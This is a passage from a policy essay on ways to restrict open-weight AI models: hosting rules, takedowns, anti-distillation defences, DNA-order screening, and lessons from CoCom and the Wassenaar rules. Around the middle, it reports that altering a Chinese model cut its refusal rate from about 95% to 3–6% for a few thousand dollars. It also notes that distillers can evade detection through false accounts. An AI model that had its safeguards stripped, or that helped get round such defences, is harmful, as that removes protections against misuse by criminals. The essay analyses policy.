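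The closest precedent is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic equipment to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its members agreed on which goods to restrict, but each country enforced the restrictions through its own laws. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after misdescribing the machines to Japanese officials. A Norwegian company supplied the computer controls. The violation became public only in 1987.

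CoCom could at least control large machines that few companies made and that needed spare parts. Advanced chips can also be controlled, but weights cannot. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons, questions whether today's controls on China will be as powerful as their supporters expect. CoCom's members were the main suppliers of the equipment they restricted, whereas China makes its own chips and supplies models to the rest of the world.

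### Cloud hosting

A hosting control would require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers and refuse those likely to misuse a model. It could also apply to businesses that run open models and sell access through an API. These businesses can detect unusual patterns of requests and close the accounts responsible, so an open model on their servers is almost as easy to contain as a closed one.

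The control would stop people who need a large model and cannot afford the hardware to run it. An attacker could avoid it by using a stolen identity, breaking into an honest customer's account, choosing a smaller model or renting hardware abroad. Governments would therefore have to persuade other countries with large data centres to adopt similar rules.

Honest customers would have to prove their identity. If companies that rent out computing power also had to check what customers were running, they might need to inspect the customers' work, which would remove much of the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to use open models. A ban on hosting any Chinese model would be simpler to enforce, but it would shut down services such as Airbnb's assistant, which runs one on American servers.

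### Download sites

The government could also order American sites to remove a dangerous model. The order would be most effective in the first hours after release, before many people had copies. Afterwards it would mainly stop casual users and automatic downloads, as Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Determined users could turn to BitTorrent or a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

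The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* objects that cutting American developers off from open models would not stop researchers elsewhere from studying and improving them. The group promotes open source, but its point about defenders is sound. When Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July, it could analyse the attack because it had GLM-5.2. A removal order would make such a model harder for an American victim to obtain, and people who turned to unofficial copies would be more likely to download a tampered file.

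A narrower order could cover only versions made for crime. The House committees reported that altering Z.ai's newest model cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Sites could remove altered versions and leave the original available, but anyone with the original and a similar budget could make another.

### Distillation from closed models

To distil a closed model, a developer needs huge numbers of its answers. Records of the model's reasoning are especially useful, because they contain the steps as well as the answer.

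In September 2026, three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on distillation. China's commerce ministry attributed the progress to basic research and sustained investment. The companies that signed the July letter rejected the charge that Kimi was based on stolen material. They also asked lawmakers to distinguish distillation, which every major laboratory uses, from unlawful copying. Nobody has shown publicly how much later the Chinese models would have appeared without distillation.

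Zhou describes new defences that Anthropic introduced in October. Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history to extract reasoning, added a system to detect bulk copying, and began limiting or banning suspicious accounts. It said these measures had cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%.

The company acknowledged that this cost it revenue and could disrupt honest users. It said the detection system's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. If that rate is measured per honest account, a company with five million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 5,000 of them.

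Distillers can use false accounts or move to a less protected service, so Anthropic asked other American companies to adopt similar defences. Even if they all did, the defences would only slow the development of future open models and couldn't remove abilities from models already published.

Government sanctions have not stopped publication either. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 while it was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company.

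### DNA synthesis orders

For biological weapons, the supply of custom DNA is a chokepoint between a model's advice and a physical organism. Researchers often order this DNA from specialised companies. A screening rule would require these companies to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open model or a textbook. It would be most effective against novices, who depend on commercial suppliers. A skilled person might find a supplier that does not screen, or make the DNA on a laboratory machine, so a rule would have to cover those machines too. AI may also help design sequences that do the same harm as a known one but look different, so screening software needs regular updates. Legitimate researchers would face some delays and might have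 to disclose confidential work.

Badly drafted export rules can interfere with such precautions. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that regulations meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

Governments had made a similar mistake with hacking tools. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for building, delivering and operating "intrusion software" to its export-control list to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such software.

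Defenders also needed to share that knowledge. Suppose a company in Texas found malicious code on its servers and asked a colleague in Berlin to help work out how it got there. Explaining the attack to that colleague could count as exporting controlled technology. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need licences to report flaws or respond to incidents across borders. A licence could take weeks, and the attacker could still be in the network during that time.

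BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the list. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose software flaws or respond to cyber incidents. Correcting the wording took four years, though security researchers could have tested it against their daily work before the group adopted it.

China's proposed restriction on technology for finding software flaws could cause the same problem, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. An exemption for incident response could work when a developer gives a model privately to a known security firm, but it would not work for weights on a public website, because the attacker could download them too.
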